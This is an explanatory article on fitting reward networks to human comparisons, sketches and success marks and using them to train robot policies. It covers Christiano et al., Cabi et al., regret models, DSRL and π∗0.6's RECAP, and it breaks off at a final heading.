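People can judge only a small share of the recordings, so it matters which ones they see. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks on different random samples of the comparisons collected so far. Their program drew about ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, and each network predicted which clip in a pair the judge would prefer. The judge then saw the pairs on which the predictions differed most. For example, a pair was a good candidate if the networks put the left clip's chance of being preferred at 10%, 50% and 90%, but not if they all put it at about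 90%.

On some tasks, choosing the pairs that the networks disagreed about most worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call disagreement a crude approximation and say it would be better to estimate how useful each answer would be. A plausible explanation is that the networks can disagree about two clips that are almost equally good, so the answer changes the reward very little. They may also disagree about strange behaviour that the policy will soon stop producing. Confusing clips don't explain the result, because a program rather than a person answered the comparisons in this test.

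Judges also need to see new recordings as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, some policies for the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies became extremely long. An untrained player rarely wins a point, so judges probably saw few winning shots in the early clips.

For each task, Cabi and colleagues first collected sketches of human demonstrations, then mostly of attempts by newly trained policies. When a policy exploited a mistake in the reward network, people sketched some of those episodes and the team retrained the network. This usually took two or three rounds. The team also included recordings from earlier tasks in the training data, because the network had to score every stored recording. A network for stacking, for example, has to give a perfect lift only partial credit and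 an arm waving in empty space none.

Failures are especially important but often scarce. Most public robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations because people collect them for imitation learning, where a failed attempt is a bad example to copy. Failures also take up robot time and can damage equipment. Tian and colleagues argue that reward models trained on such data score attempts too highly. They recorded a robot lifting a lid with both hands and knocking it into a bowl that the instruction said to avoid. Three existing reward models still gave the attempt high scores.

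RoboReward trained one version of its model on successful demonstrations and RoboArena's mixture of successes and failures. This version's grades were wrong by 1.45 levels on average. A second version was also trained on artificial failures, made by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with instructions that the robot had not carried out, and its average error was 0.85. The test set contained artificial failures of the same kinds, which favoured the second version. The error hardly changed on RoboArena's own episodes, where the first version had already been trained on real failures.

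Some teams now make sure judges see real failures too. Chen and colleagues drew their 100 pairs from a mixture of early policy attempts and human-controlled ones, including failed attempts. Zhai and colleagues had operators deliberately cause missed grasps, collisions, and dropped or misplaced objects, often followed by a recovery. In 41% of their annotated videos, progress falls at least once.

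## How a reward network is fitted to the judgements

At each moment of an episode, a reward network takes in the robot's sensor data and outputs one number, the predicted reward. Fitting the network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the outputs agree with people's judgements.

The network's input depends on the robot. Christiano and colleagues fed the simulator's readings and the robot's action through two layers of 64 units each for their simulated robots. For the Atari games, they used the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, so that the network could detect motion. They also blacked out the score, because the network could otherwise have read the reward from the picture instead of learning it from people. Cabi and colleagues combined camera images of a real arm with the arm's own position readings. Their network's output lies between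 0 and 1, the range of a reward sketch. Other networks output a single number for a whole episode, as RoboReward does with its grades from 1 to 5.

### Learning from comparisons

A judge gives one answer about a pair of clips, but the network has to score every moment in them. Christiano and colleagues therefore add up the predicted rewards over each clip. If the sums are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the chance that a person prefers clip 1 is:

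$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. The second form shows that only the difference between the sums matters. Similarly, in chess, the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected result of a game.

Training minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which for a single answer is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. Suppose the sums are 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, which gives a predicted probability of 0.73 that the judge prefers clip 1. The loss is 0.31 if the judge does prefer clip 1 and 1.31 if the judge prefers clip 2. A tie counts as half of each answer, so its loss is 0.81, and it would be lowest, at 0.69, if the two sums were equal. Stanford presents the method as ordinary classification, in which the network learns to sort each pair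 into a better and a worse attempt as the judge does. If people rank several attempts at once, every pair in the ranking can serve as a comparison, so a ranking of four attempts gives six comparisons.

After each batch of answers, training changes the weights slightly to lower the loss. In the example, if the judge prefers clip 1, the change raises $R_1$ and lowers $R_2$ with a push of strength 0.27. If the judge prefers clip 2, which was the less expected answer, the push is in the opposite direction and has strength 0.73. Every step in a clip gets the same push, because the judge does not say which moment decided the choice. The network learns which steps matter from many comparisons. If judges like firm grips, steps with a firm grip appear mostly in preferred clips, so their predicted reward rises. Steps in which the arm crosses the table appear in both preferred and rejected clips, so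 the pushes on them largely cancel.

The basic formula treats mistakes on easy pairs as almost impossible. If the sums differ by 10, it gives the worse clip a chance of about 1 in 22,000, so a judge who presses the wrong key produces an enormous loss. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. They assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the prediction to $0.9P + 0.05$:

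| Difference between the sums | Chance of preferring the higher clip | Loss if the judge prefers the lower one | Chance, allowing for random answers | Loss, allowing for random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 0.71 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3.05 | 0.91 | 2.38 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 10.00 | 0.95 | 2.99 |

With the allowance, no single answer can produce a loss above 3.00, so one slip cannot outweigh dozens of careful judgements.

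### Why the level of the reward is arbitrary

Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine whether an ordinary step should earn −1, 0 or 5, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the predicted chances unchanged. If each clip has 15 steps and the network adds 0.1 to every predicted reward, the sums rise from 2 and 1 to 3.5 and 2.5, but their difference is still 1 and the predicted chance is still 0.73. Christiano and colleagues shift the rewards to an average of zero and scale them to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes the predicted chances (doubling the sums in the example raises 0.73 to 0.88) but not which policy is best.

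Adding a constant to the reward at every step does no harm if every episode has the same length. But Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that it can reverse the task if episodes can end early. Suppose an arm gets −1 at every step until it lifts a ball, which ends the episode. Lifting the ball after 10 steps gives a total of −10 and hovering for 100 steps gives −100, so the arm should lift the ball quickly. If the network adds 2 to every step, the totals become 10 and 100, so the arm should hover. Both rewards fit the comparisons equally well. Knox and colleagues suggest that this problem may be part of the reason researchers so often make all episodes the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did.

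Another remedy is to let clips run past the end of the episode and fix the reward there at zero. If the arm lifts the ball in the first step of a three-step clip, which ends the episode, the clip contains one predicted reward and two zeros. Adding 2 to every predicted reward then raises this clip's sum by 2, but raises the sum by 6 for a three-step clip in which the episode doesn't end. The difference between the sums changes, so people's answers contain some information about the right level for the rewards.

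### Learning from reward sketches

A reward sketch gives a height for every frame. People largely agree on the order of frames but draw on different scales, so training the network to reproduce the heights by regression would work badly. A network trained to minimise the squared error would predict heights somewhere between the scales, which would not match anyone's sketch.

Cabi and colleagues therefore use two *hinge losses*, which are zero once a condition is met and grow in proportion to how far the network falls short of it. The first concerns the order of frames. Let $s(x)$ be the height of the sketch at frame $x$ and $r(x)$ the network's output. For two frames from the same episode, where the sketch is higher at $x_q$ than at $x_t$ by more than 0.2, the ranking loss is:

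$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\{0,\; r(x_t) - r(x_q) + 0.1\}$$

The loss for a pair of frames is zero when the network scores the better frame at least 0.1 higher. Pairs whose values in the sketch differ by less than 0.2 are left out, so small wobbles of the annotator's hand do not affect training. In a sketch that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 20 seconds, two frames must be at least four seconds apart to count.

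The second loss concerns success. A frame counts as successful if its sketch is above 0.85:

$$L_{\text{success}} = \begin{cases} \max\{0,\; 0.9 - r(x)\} & \text{if } s(x) > 0.85 \\ \max\{0,\; r(x) - 0.7\} & \text{if } s(x) < 0.85 \end{cases}$$

Successful frames should score at least 0.9 and all others at most 0.7. The total loss is $L_{\text{rank}} + 10\,L_{\text{success}}$, which weights errors about success ten times as heavily as errors about order.

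Suppose an arm has to stack a green block on a red one. In frame A it has just gripped the green block, and the sketch is at 0.5. In frame B the green block rests on the red one, and the sketch is at 0.95. An early version of the network outputs 0.60 for A and 0.65 for B.

- The sketch differs by 0.45, so the pair counts. The ranking loss is 0.60 − 0.65 + 0.1 = 0.05, because the order is right but the gap is too small.
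- Frame B is a success and should score at least 0.9, so its success loss is 0.9 − 0.65 = 0.25.
- Frame A is not a success, and its score is already below 0.7, so its success loss is 0.

The total is 0.05 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.55. If training raises B to 0.92 and leaves A unchanged, every condition holds and the loss is zero. A second person who drew the same frames at 0.3 and 0.9 would have produced the same losses.

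The success loss does depend on the absolute height of the sketch, but only on whether it is above 0.85. The green band in the drawing tool shows people where success begins, so they are more likely to agree about this height than about others. The two success thresholds also fix the level of the reward, which comparisons of clips do not. The ranking loss never compares frames from different recordings, so the thresholds are the only link between episodes. Nothing in the training directly requires half-finished stacks in different episodes to score the same.

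### Keeping the network from memorising the answers

With only a few hundred comparisons to train on, a neural network can learn the peculiarities of individual clips instead of what makes a clip good. Christiano and colleagues took several precautions against this.

The researchers used an *ensemble* of three networks, whose disagreement guided the choice of clips to judge. To make a training set for each network, they drew as many comparisons as they had collected, at random and with repeats allowed. This leaves out about $1/e$, or 37%, of the comparisons (about 257 out of 700), and the researchers held out the same fraction to test each network. Because each network's output has an arbitrary level and scale, they normalised the three outputs separately before averaging them to get the reward. Averaging can help when one network gives an odd clip a high score by accident, because the other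 two may not.

Christiano and colleagues also used the held-out comparisons to set a penalty on large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit every detail of the training data. They adjusted the penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. If the training loss is 0.40, for example, the held-out loss should be between 0.44 and 0.60. A higher value suggests that the network is memorising answers and needs a stronger penalty, while a lower one suggests that the penalty is preventing it from learning. In some tasks they also used *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot rely too much on any of them.

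On the Atari games, the researchers trained the reward network on 500 comparisons before the policy started learning, because an untrained reward network could have led the policy to learn bad behaviour that it might never unlearn. Later they trained the network on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would have enough influence.

These precautions help less if many answers are wrong. An allowance for 10% random answers covers wrong answers on about 5% of easy pairs, because half of the random answers are right by luck. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) tested higher error rates on a simulated arm that had to press a button. The answers came from a program that was set to get some of them wrong. An existing method that learned from comparisons succeeded in 16% of attempts when 10% of the answers were wrong, and in 2% when 15% were wrong.

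The researchers' own method starts from a rough reward written by an engineer or a language model, such as one based on the distances from gripper to object and from object to goal. The network learns a correction between −1 and 1, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses the sum of the rough reward and the correction. With an engineer's rough reward, the success rate was 99% at the lower error rate and 46% at the higher one. When the researchers reversed the rough reward's sign and all answers were correct, the arm still learned the task, because the network also receives the rough reward as an input and can learn that low values are good.

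### Testing the parts of the fit

Christiano and colleagues tested their design by changing one part at a time, with a program judging the clips instead of a person. They say that early experiments showed that the precautions helped, but they draw no general conclusion from the tests without the ensemble or without the weight penalty. Removing the ensemble also changed how clips were chosen for judging, because the usual method relied on differences between the networks' predictions. With only one network, the clips had to be chosen at random.

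Comparisons worked better than exact reward totals on the simulated robots, and the two kinds of loss help to explain why. Suppose three clips have true totals of 1, 2 and 100. A network that predicts 2, 1 and 100 gets the order of the first two clips wrong but has a squared error of only 2. A network that predicts 1, 2 and 90 gets the order right but has a squared error of 100. Training on totals therefore concentrates on the largest numbers, while the loss for comparisons has a separate term for each pair.

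The formula also helps explain why the network learned more from a clip than from a single frame, but less per frame. A clip of a simulated robot lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps. An answer about two frames adjusts the predictions for only those two frames, while an answer about two clips adjusts them for 30 to 120 steps but does not show which steps mattered.

With 1,400 of the program's comparisons, the policies for the simulated robots did slightly better than policies trained on the written reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the network gave some reward to behaviour that usually comes before high reward, which would have made it a better progress reward than the original. They say small changes in the scale of the rewards could also explain the result.

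### Do people add up rewards?

The formula assumes that a judge adds up the reward in each clip and ignores everything else, such as whether a good moment comes early or late, or whether the robot is about to crash when the clip ends. The instructions encouraged this way of judging by telling people to consider only what they saw happen.

Knox and colleagues doubt that people judge clips by the sum of their rewards. They describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is racing towards the wall but has not hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. In the second, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape and loses a little reward. The first clip has the higher sum, but most people would probably prefer the second.

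They propose that people judge by *regret*, which is how much a clip falls short of the best the robot could have done. If every action has a predictable result, the regret of a clip is:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from situation $s$ onwards. Suppose an arm is five steps from a ball and gets −1 per step until it reaches it, so $V^*$ is −5 at the start. In one clip the arm moves two steps closer. It collects −2 and is now three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another clip it moves two steps away. It also collects −2 but is now seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Because both clips have the same sum of rewards, the usual formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Using negative regret in place of the sums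 gives the first clip a 98% chance.

When luck affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues consider only the quality of the decisions, so buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even if the ticket wins.

One test of the idea used a simple delivery game in which a van moves around a grid. Each move costs money, reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep loses 50. After learning the game, fifty people gave 1,812 judgements on pairs of short clips. Guessing would give an average loss of 0.69. The summed-reward model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, meaning they typically assigned probabilities of about 54% and 57% to the answers people gave. The regret model predicted the judgements better, but neither model predicted them well, partly because some people answered "same" and no model can have a loss below 0.69 on a tie.

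The difference also affected the learned rewards, mainly when there were few judgements. With about 18 to 90 judgements, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected some of the judgements specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them. A grid with known prices is much simpler than a video of a robot folding cloth, where few judges could work out the best continuation. *SP3O* (2026) makes a similar objection to the regret model and proposes a model between the two.

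### Why the usual formula often works anyway

If people judge by regret, a network fitted with the summed-reward formula learns the *advantage* of each action instead of its reward, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The advantage is 0 for the best action in a situation and negative for any other. For the arm, a step towards the ball has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, because the arm wastes that step and needs another to undo it.

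The advantage works very well as a reward because the best policy is the same as under the true reward, and the robot learns whether each action was a mistake without waiting for the end of the episode. In simulated grid tasks, a standard algorithm learned faster with the learned advantage than with the true reward. In principle, the robot could skip reinforcement learning and choose the action with the highest advantage.

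Errors in the level of the learned advantage also affect the robot's behaviour when the advantage is used as a reward. If the network gives the best actions slightly more than 0, a robot that can return to its starting point with a positive total will do better by looping forever than by finishing. If every such loop has a negative total, the robot will try to end the episode, even in tasks where it should carry on. Knox and colleagues compared using the learned advantage as a reward with choosing the highest-advantage action directly. The results differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those they correctly predicted from the loop totals which method would do better. Letting clips run past the end of the episode brought the values of the best actions closer to 0 but did not remove the error completely.

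Showing judges complete episodes can make it unnecessary to choose between the models. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the models agree when both episodes share a starting situation and an ending situation, provided that actions have predictable results. The start and end values are then the same for both episodes and cancel out. Short clips usually differ in these values, so the resulting preference depends on how a judge treats them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a model in which people add the reward they expect after the clip to the reward within it, but do not subtract the value of the starting position. Under that model, a clip that begins with the ball already in the gripper gets credit for that position, which it would not get under regret.

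### Changing how people judge

Researchers can also try to make people's judgements fit the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught ten people to judge the delivery game by summed reward and ten others to judge it by regret. Another ten did not receive either kind of training. Both kinds of training brought people's answers closer to the intended model, but only the regret training led to better learned rewards. The rewards learned from people trained to add up rewards led to comparatively poor driving.

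When people learned to judge in the delivery game and then moved to a different game, only the training in summed reward still had an effect, not the training in regret. The researchers suspect that calculating regret while learning a new game was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question was easier but had significant effects only in some settings.

People's answers also depend on how capable they think the robot is. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff, which is better for a perfect driver, or a longer road away from it, which is better for a clumsy one. In a simulated version, they trained agents that took a random action half the time. The agents earned an average total reward of −8.45 when trained on judgements made as if the agent were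 perfect, and −7.36 when the judgements took the randomness into account.

Dandekar and colleagues then showed one group of people a car driving well and another group the car drifting across lanes and crashing. Afterwards, both groups compared pairs of driving videos in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. The group that had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than the group that had seen good driving. The effect was small, with 46 people in each group, and neither group differed significantly from a third that had seen no video first. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing judges a representative sample of the current policy's attempts before asking what they prefer. If the sample leaves out failures, judges could favour behaviour that the robot cannot carry out safely.

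## How the learned reward trains the control policy

A reward network scores each moment of an attempt, but the policy still has to learn which actions lead to high scores. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward network and the policy at the same time, in simulation. In 2019, Cabi and colleagues used a reward network to score a large archive of recordings, then trained the policy on the scored recordings without running the robot. Much of the work on real robots in 2025 and 2026 starts with a policy that has learned from demonstrations and succeeds some of the time, then uses human judgements to make it reliable.

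Most of these systems include a *value function*, a network that predicts how much reward the robot will collect from a given situation onwards. Suppose it predicts a total of 8 for an arm that is touching a ball. The arm closes its fingers and gets a reward of 0.5, and the prediction rises to 9. Ignoring discounting, the action turned out 0.5 + 9 − 8 = 1.5 better than expected. This difference is the action's *advantage*, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. (The advantage in the previous section compared an action with the best possible one, so it could never be above 0. Here the comparison is with what the policy usually achieves.)

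### Practising while people judge

Three processes run side by side in the system that Christiano and colleagues built:

1. The policy controls the simulated robot. The reward network scores each step, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to raise the total.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from recent attempts and shows them to a person, who compares them.
3. Another program fits the reward network to the comparisons and passes the updated network back to the first process.

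The processes run asynchronously, so the robot keeps practising while a judge decides. The judges gave feedback on less than 1% of the robot's experience.

Because the reward network keeps learning, the same behaviour can receive different rewards at different times. Early on, an arm might receive a high reward for moving towards a ball. Once people have compared some grasps, the network may give most of the reward for a firm grip, which makes the value function's old predictions wrong. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose *policy gradient* algorithms, which had already worked on problems with changing rewards. These algorithms learn from the policy's latest attempts, so they have no large store of old rewards to correct. For the robots, the researchers used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy.

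A changing reward also makes exploration harder. A policy usually becomes less random as it improves, so if judges then begin to prefer a new behaviour, the policy may rarely produce it. To address this, the researchers adjusted TRPO's *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping actions varied. They left every other setting at values that work for ordinary reinforcement learning.

The eight simulated robot tasks ranged from balancing a pole to moving on four legs. With 700 human comparisons per task, average performance was close to that of policies trained on the written reward, but training was less stable and the results varied more. Each task had only one run with human answers, so the evidence about variation between runs comes from experiments in which a program did the judging.

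These tasks were fairly easy for a reward network because most of the written rewards were linear functions of distances, positions and speeds, and the network received exact readings from the simulator. On the Atari games it had to work from screen images, and the results were more mixed. When a program made the comparisons, 3,300 were enough to match or approach ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and the shooting game BeamRider. On Seaquest and Qbert the policy learned more slowly but eventually came close to that level. On Space Invaders and Breakout it never reached it, even with 5,500 comparisons.

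Running everything at once also makes the robot's progress depend on when people answer. If a judge falls behind, the policy keeps training on an outdated reward. The Hopper improved unevenly because one contractor did not keep to the usual labelling schedule.

### Scoring an archive of recordings

A real arm cannot run faster than real time, as a simulator can, so Cabi and colleagues kept the data from everything their robot did, regardless of the task or how well it went. The robot, a Sawyer arm with a two-fingered gripper, worked over a basket of objects and took ten actions a second. The archive grew to over 400 hours of video from several cameras, together with the arm's position readings and actions.

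To teach the robot a new task, the team went through these steps:

1. An operator steers the arm through the task several times, using a six-axis mouse or a virtual reality controller.
2. People draw reward sketches for a small number of episodes from the archive.
3. A reward network learns from the sketches and then scores every frame in the archive for the new task.
4. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on the scored recordings.
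5. The team runs the policy on the arm and adds the new recordings to the archive. People sketch some of them if the reward network needs correcting.

Old recordings can help train a policy for a new task once that task's reward network has scored them. Suppose that in a 20-second episode the arm lifted a green block to stack it, but dropped it. A reward network for lifting gives the middle of the episode a high score, while one for stacking gives it an intermediate score, so the episode can help train both policies. The number of sketches needed for a task doesn't have to grow with the archive.

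Each stored step contains an observation $x$, the action $a$ that the robot took, the reward $r$ from the network, and the next observation $x'$. A value function for actions, written $Q(x, a)$, predicts the total reward if the robot takes action $a$ now and follows the policy $\pi$ afterwards. Training moves each prediction towards this target:

$$r + \gamma\, Q(x', \pi(x'))$$

If the reward is 0.6, the prediction for the next step is 20 and the discount factor is 0.99, the target is 0.6 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.4. Training would therefore raise a prediction of 19. At the same time, it adjusts the policy towards actions with higher $Q$.

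The action $\pi(x')$ can differ from what the robot did in the recording. This lets the policy combine a good approach from one episode with a good grasp from another, even if no single episode contains both. But $Q$ may be too high for an action that no recording contains, and the robot makes no new attempts during training that could expose the error. Many offline methods therefore penalise unfamiliar actions. Cabi and colleagues used no such correction, and they think their method still worked because their archive was so varied.

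They made two other choices that helped. Their $Q$ predicted a probability for each possible total reward rather than a single average, an approach called *distributional* reinforcement learning. They also drew a quarter of each training batch from recordings of the target task, because a purely random batch might contain little relevant data.

The stacking policy took three rounds. The first version picked up the green block and dropped it, the second tried to put it on the red one, and the third succeeded.

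### How well the archive worked

The team tested lifting and stacking under three conditions, with ten starting arrangements in each. The normal condition used basic rectangular green blocks and large red objects near the centre. The hard condition used less familiar shapes and smaller red objects in varied places, and the last used green objects that were not in the training data. An operator judged whether each attempt succeeded. The table shows these results, along with those for policies trained without some part of the method:

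| Training | Lifting: normal / hard / unseen | Stacking: normal / hard / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80% / 80% / 50% | 60% / 40% / 40% |
| No recordings of random movement | 80% / 70% / 20% | 50% / 30% / 30% |
| Only recordings of the target task | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% / 0% |
| A single average instead of a distribution | 30% / 20% / 10% | 20% / 0% / 0% |

A policy for lifting a cloth succeeded in 74% of 50 attempts from random starting positions. In some stacking episodes, the trained policy was faster than a human operator.

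Each percentage in the table comes from only ten attempts, so a difference of ten points is a single attempt. Even so, using only on-task recordings clearly made the results worse. The full method succeeded in 35 of 60 attempts across both tasks, and the on-task version in 1 of 60. Both versions used the same reward network, so the difference arose in training the policy. This is surprising, because recordings of the target task look most like the behaviour the policy has to learn.

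Cabi and colleagues credit the variety of the archive, but the experiment doesn't separate variety from quantity. Lifting accounted for about 8,500 of the 37,900 episodes in this part of the archive and stacking for about 10,300, so the on-task policies each had roughly a quarter of the data.

About a third of the archive consisted of recordings in which a script moved the gripper to random places and opened and closed it at random times, mostly in empty space. Policies trained without these recordings succeeded in 28 of 60 attempts, compared with 35 when the recordings were included. The drop could be chance, although it was largest for lifting unfamiliar objects. If the effect is real, it may be because the policy needs examples of actions that achieve nothing, since it cannot try them itself.

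### Inserting a USB key

Cabi and colleagues also trained a policy live on a real robot, which had to insert a USB key into a computer. The policy started from scratch and did not use the archive. They first collected 100 human demonstrations and sketched rewards for them. The robot then practised in 15-second episodes, and a person added reward sketches as it learned. Both the policy and the reward network used images from a camera on the robot's wrist.

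On average over three repetitions, the policy passed 80% success within 8 hours. That is enough time for around 1,900 full-length episodes, and a person added about 65 sketches during it. The finished policy could insert the key even when someone moved the socket during an attempt, which had not happened in training.

The setup made the task more manageable by starting each episode with the gripper inside a space 6 centimetres across in each direction and using a safety controller to limit the force on the key. An episode also ended if the gripper reached the edge of a slightly larger space. Since a sketched reward is never negative, the robot could only lose reward by leaving this space early.

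### Starting from demonstrations

Current systems often begin with a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the robot's movements. It learns these movements by imitating demonstrations of many tasks. According to Physical Intelligence's own account, *π∗0.6* (2025), getting such a policy to succeed half the time is not hard, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard. The robot can improve with practice, but if it copied all its own attempts it would learn to repeat its mistakes, so it needs some judgement of which attempts, or which parts of them, were good.

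A policy that already succeeds in one attempt out of five can learn solely from a person marking each practice attempt as a success or a failure, a much simpler judgement than a comparison or a sketch. Several recent systems train this way and have no reward network.

Changing the policy is the harder part. Many robot policies are now *diffusion policies*, which start with random numbers, or *noise*, and turn them into an action over several steps. They learn to do this by removing noise added to demonstrated actions during training. *Flow matching*, which π0 uses, works similarly. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have to trace the effect of each weight through all the steps, which takes a lot of computation and can be unstable.

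### Learning which noise to use

Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by leaving the large policy unchanged. Their method, diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL), relies on the fact that some diffusion policies always produce the same action when given the same camera image and the same noise (a set of random numbers). Different noise may produce a different action, such as grasping a mug by its rim instead of its handle.

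DSRL adds a small network that chooses the noise:

1. The original policy makes 10 or 20 attempts with random noise, and the robot stores them.
2. In each new attempt, the small network looks at the situation and outputs noise. The frozen policy turns this noise into an action, and the robot carries it out.
3. The episode earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. A value function learns which noise leads to success in which situation, and the small network shifts towards noise with a higher predicted value.

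The small network treats the frozen policy as part of the robot. It only has to learn which of the policy's existing options to use, not how to grasp. The researchers keep the noise within a limited range because extreme values were rare in the frozen policy's training and may make it behave unpredictably.

In its simulated tasks, π0 plans 50 steps at a time with 32 numbers for each step, so the small network would have to choose 1,600 numbers. To make this easier, Wagenmaker and colleagues had it choose 32 and repeated them for every step. Training the small network for the real robot required a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, while retraining all of π0 requires about 70 gigabytes.

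The next table gives the success counts on real robots. The last two tasks come from the test with human success marks in *RoboReward*.

| Task | Starting policy | Before | After | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a bowl | Trained on 10 demonstrations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | About 40 episodes |
| Turn on a toaster | π0 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 80 episodes |
| Put a spoon on a plate | π0 | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 65 episodes |
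| Put a toy monkey on a towel | Trained on many tasks | 1 of 20 | 15 of 20 | At least 86 episodes |
| Open a drawer | Trained on many tasks | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | At least 86 episodes |

The result for the spoon could be chance, but the other improvements are large. On the cube task, the researchers also tried an algorithm that trained a new policy from the same ten demonstrations and its own practice. That policy failed all ten test attempts, even when a person had corrected it during training. The demonstrations were evidently more useful for training a diffusion policy that was then steered.

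DSRL can only choose among actions that the frozen policy can produce. If the robot grasped the mug by its rim in every demonstration, there may be no noise that leads to a grasp on the handle. Wagenmaker and colleagues say they have no clear way to predict how much a given policy can improve. The policy's initial success rate is a poor guide. On ten simulated tasks where DSRL used only stored data, the original policies succeeded at most 3% of the time. Steering raised success to between 10% and 93% on eight of the tasks and left the other two at 0%.

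*You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) objects that DSRL needs several extra networks and careful tuning, and that repeating the noise removes variation between the steps of a plan. It proposes using one fixed set of noise values in all situations, which needs no extra network. *OGPO* (2026) instead retrains the whole policy.

### How π∗0.6 uses success marks

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, also retrain the whole policy. π∗0.6 is a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, and its first training used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. The company's method for improving it, RECAP, starts with attempts at a task such as folding a shirt. An operator may take over to correct a mistake, and at the end the episode gets a mark for success or failure. A fixed rule turns that mark into a reward:

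$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step, if the episode succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step, if it failed} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

In a successful episode, the total reward from any moment onwards is minus the number of steps still to go, so if folding a shirt takes another 4,000 steps, the total is −4,000. In a failed episode, the total is very low at every moment because the constant $C_{\text{fail}}$ is large.

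The value function learns to predict these totals from the camera images and the instruction. Human judgement enters the system through the mark, which determines the totals but is not an input to the value function. A single mark affects the totals for thousands of moments, and nobody has to say which action caused a failure.

In Physical Intelligence's example of making espresso, a robot that picks up the machine's handled filter at a bad angle may struggle to insert it later. One failed episode isn't enough to identify the grasp as the mistake, because every moment in the episode gets a low total. But if episodes with the bad grasp fail more often or take longer, the value function will learn to predict a lower total as soon as that grasp occurs.

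A program then compares predictions 50 steps apart. Suppose the prediction is −4,000 at first and −3,900 fifty steps later. The robot has lost 50 in reward over those steps, so the advantage is −50 − 3,900 + 4,000 = 50. It has done 100 steps' worth of work in 50. If the prediction stays at −4,000 because the robot is fumbling, the advantage is −50. If the shirt slips and the prediction falls to −4,500, it is −550. (The network actually predicts values between −1 and 0, scaled by the longest episode for the task.)

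The program labels an action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise. During practice on a new task, the team usually sets the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's recent actions are positive. The operator's corrections always count as positive because the team assumes an expert's corrections are good.

### Imitating everything, with labels

The policy then learns by imitating all the recorded actions, including the bad ones, with either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input. When the robot is working, the input always includes "Advantage: positive".

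Suppose that in one situation the recordings show the robot grasping a shirt by the collar 40% of the time and by the sleeve 60% of the time. The program labels 75% of the collar grasps positive, but only 25% of the sleeve grasps. Positive collar grasps are then 30% of all grasps, and positive sleeve grasps are 15%. A policy that has learned these proportions will grasp the collar two times out of three when it is given the label "positive".

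The effect can be made stronger. If $\pi(a)$ is the chance of an action without any label and $\pi(a \mid \text{positive})$ its chance with the positive label, the adjusted chance is proportional to:

$$\pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid \text{positive})}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is the policy with the positive label. With $\beta = 2$, the chance of a collar grasp in the example rises from 67% to 86%. Amin and colleagues found that high values of $\beta$ could make the movements too aggressive, so they rely mostly on the threshold. They leave out the label in 30% of the training examples so that the policy can be used both with and without it.

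Before each new round, they update the value function with all the recordings from the task so far. They restart both networks from their original general training rather than from the previous round, to help prevent gradual drift.

### What π∗0.6 achieved

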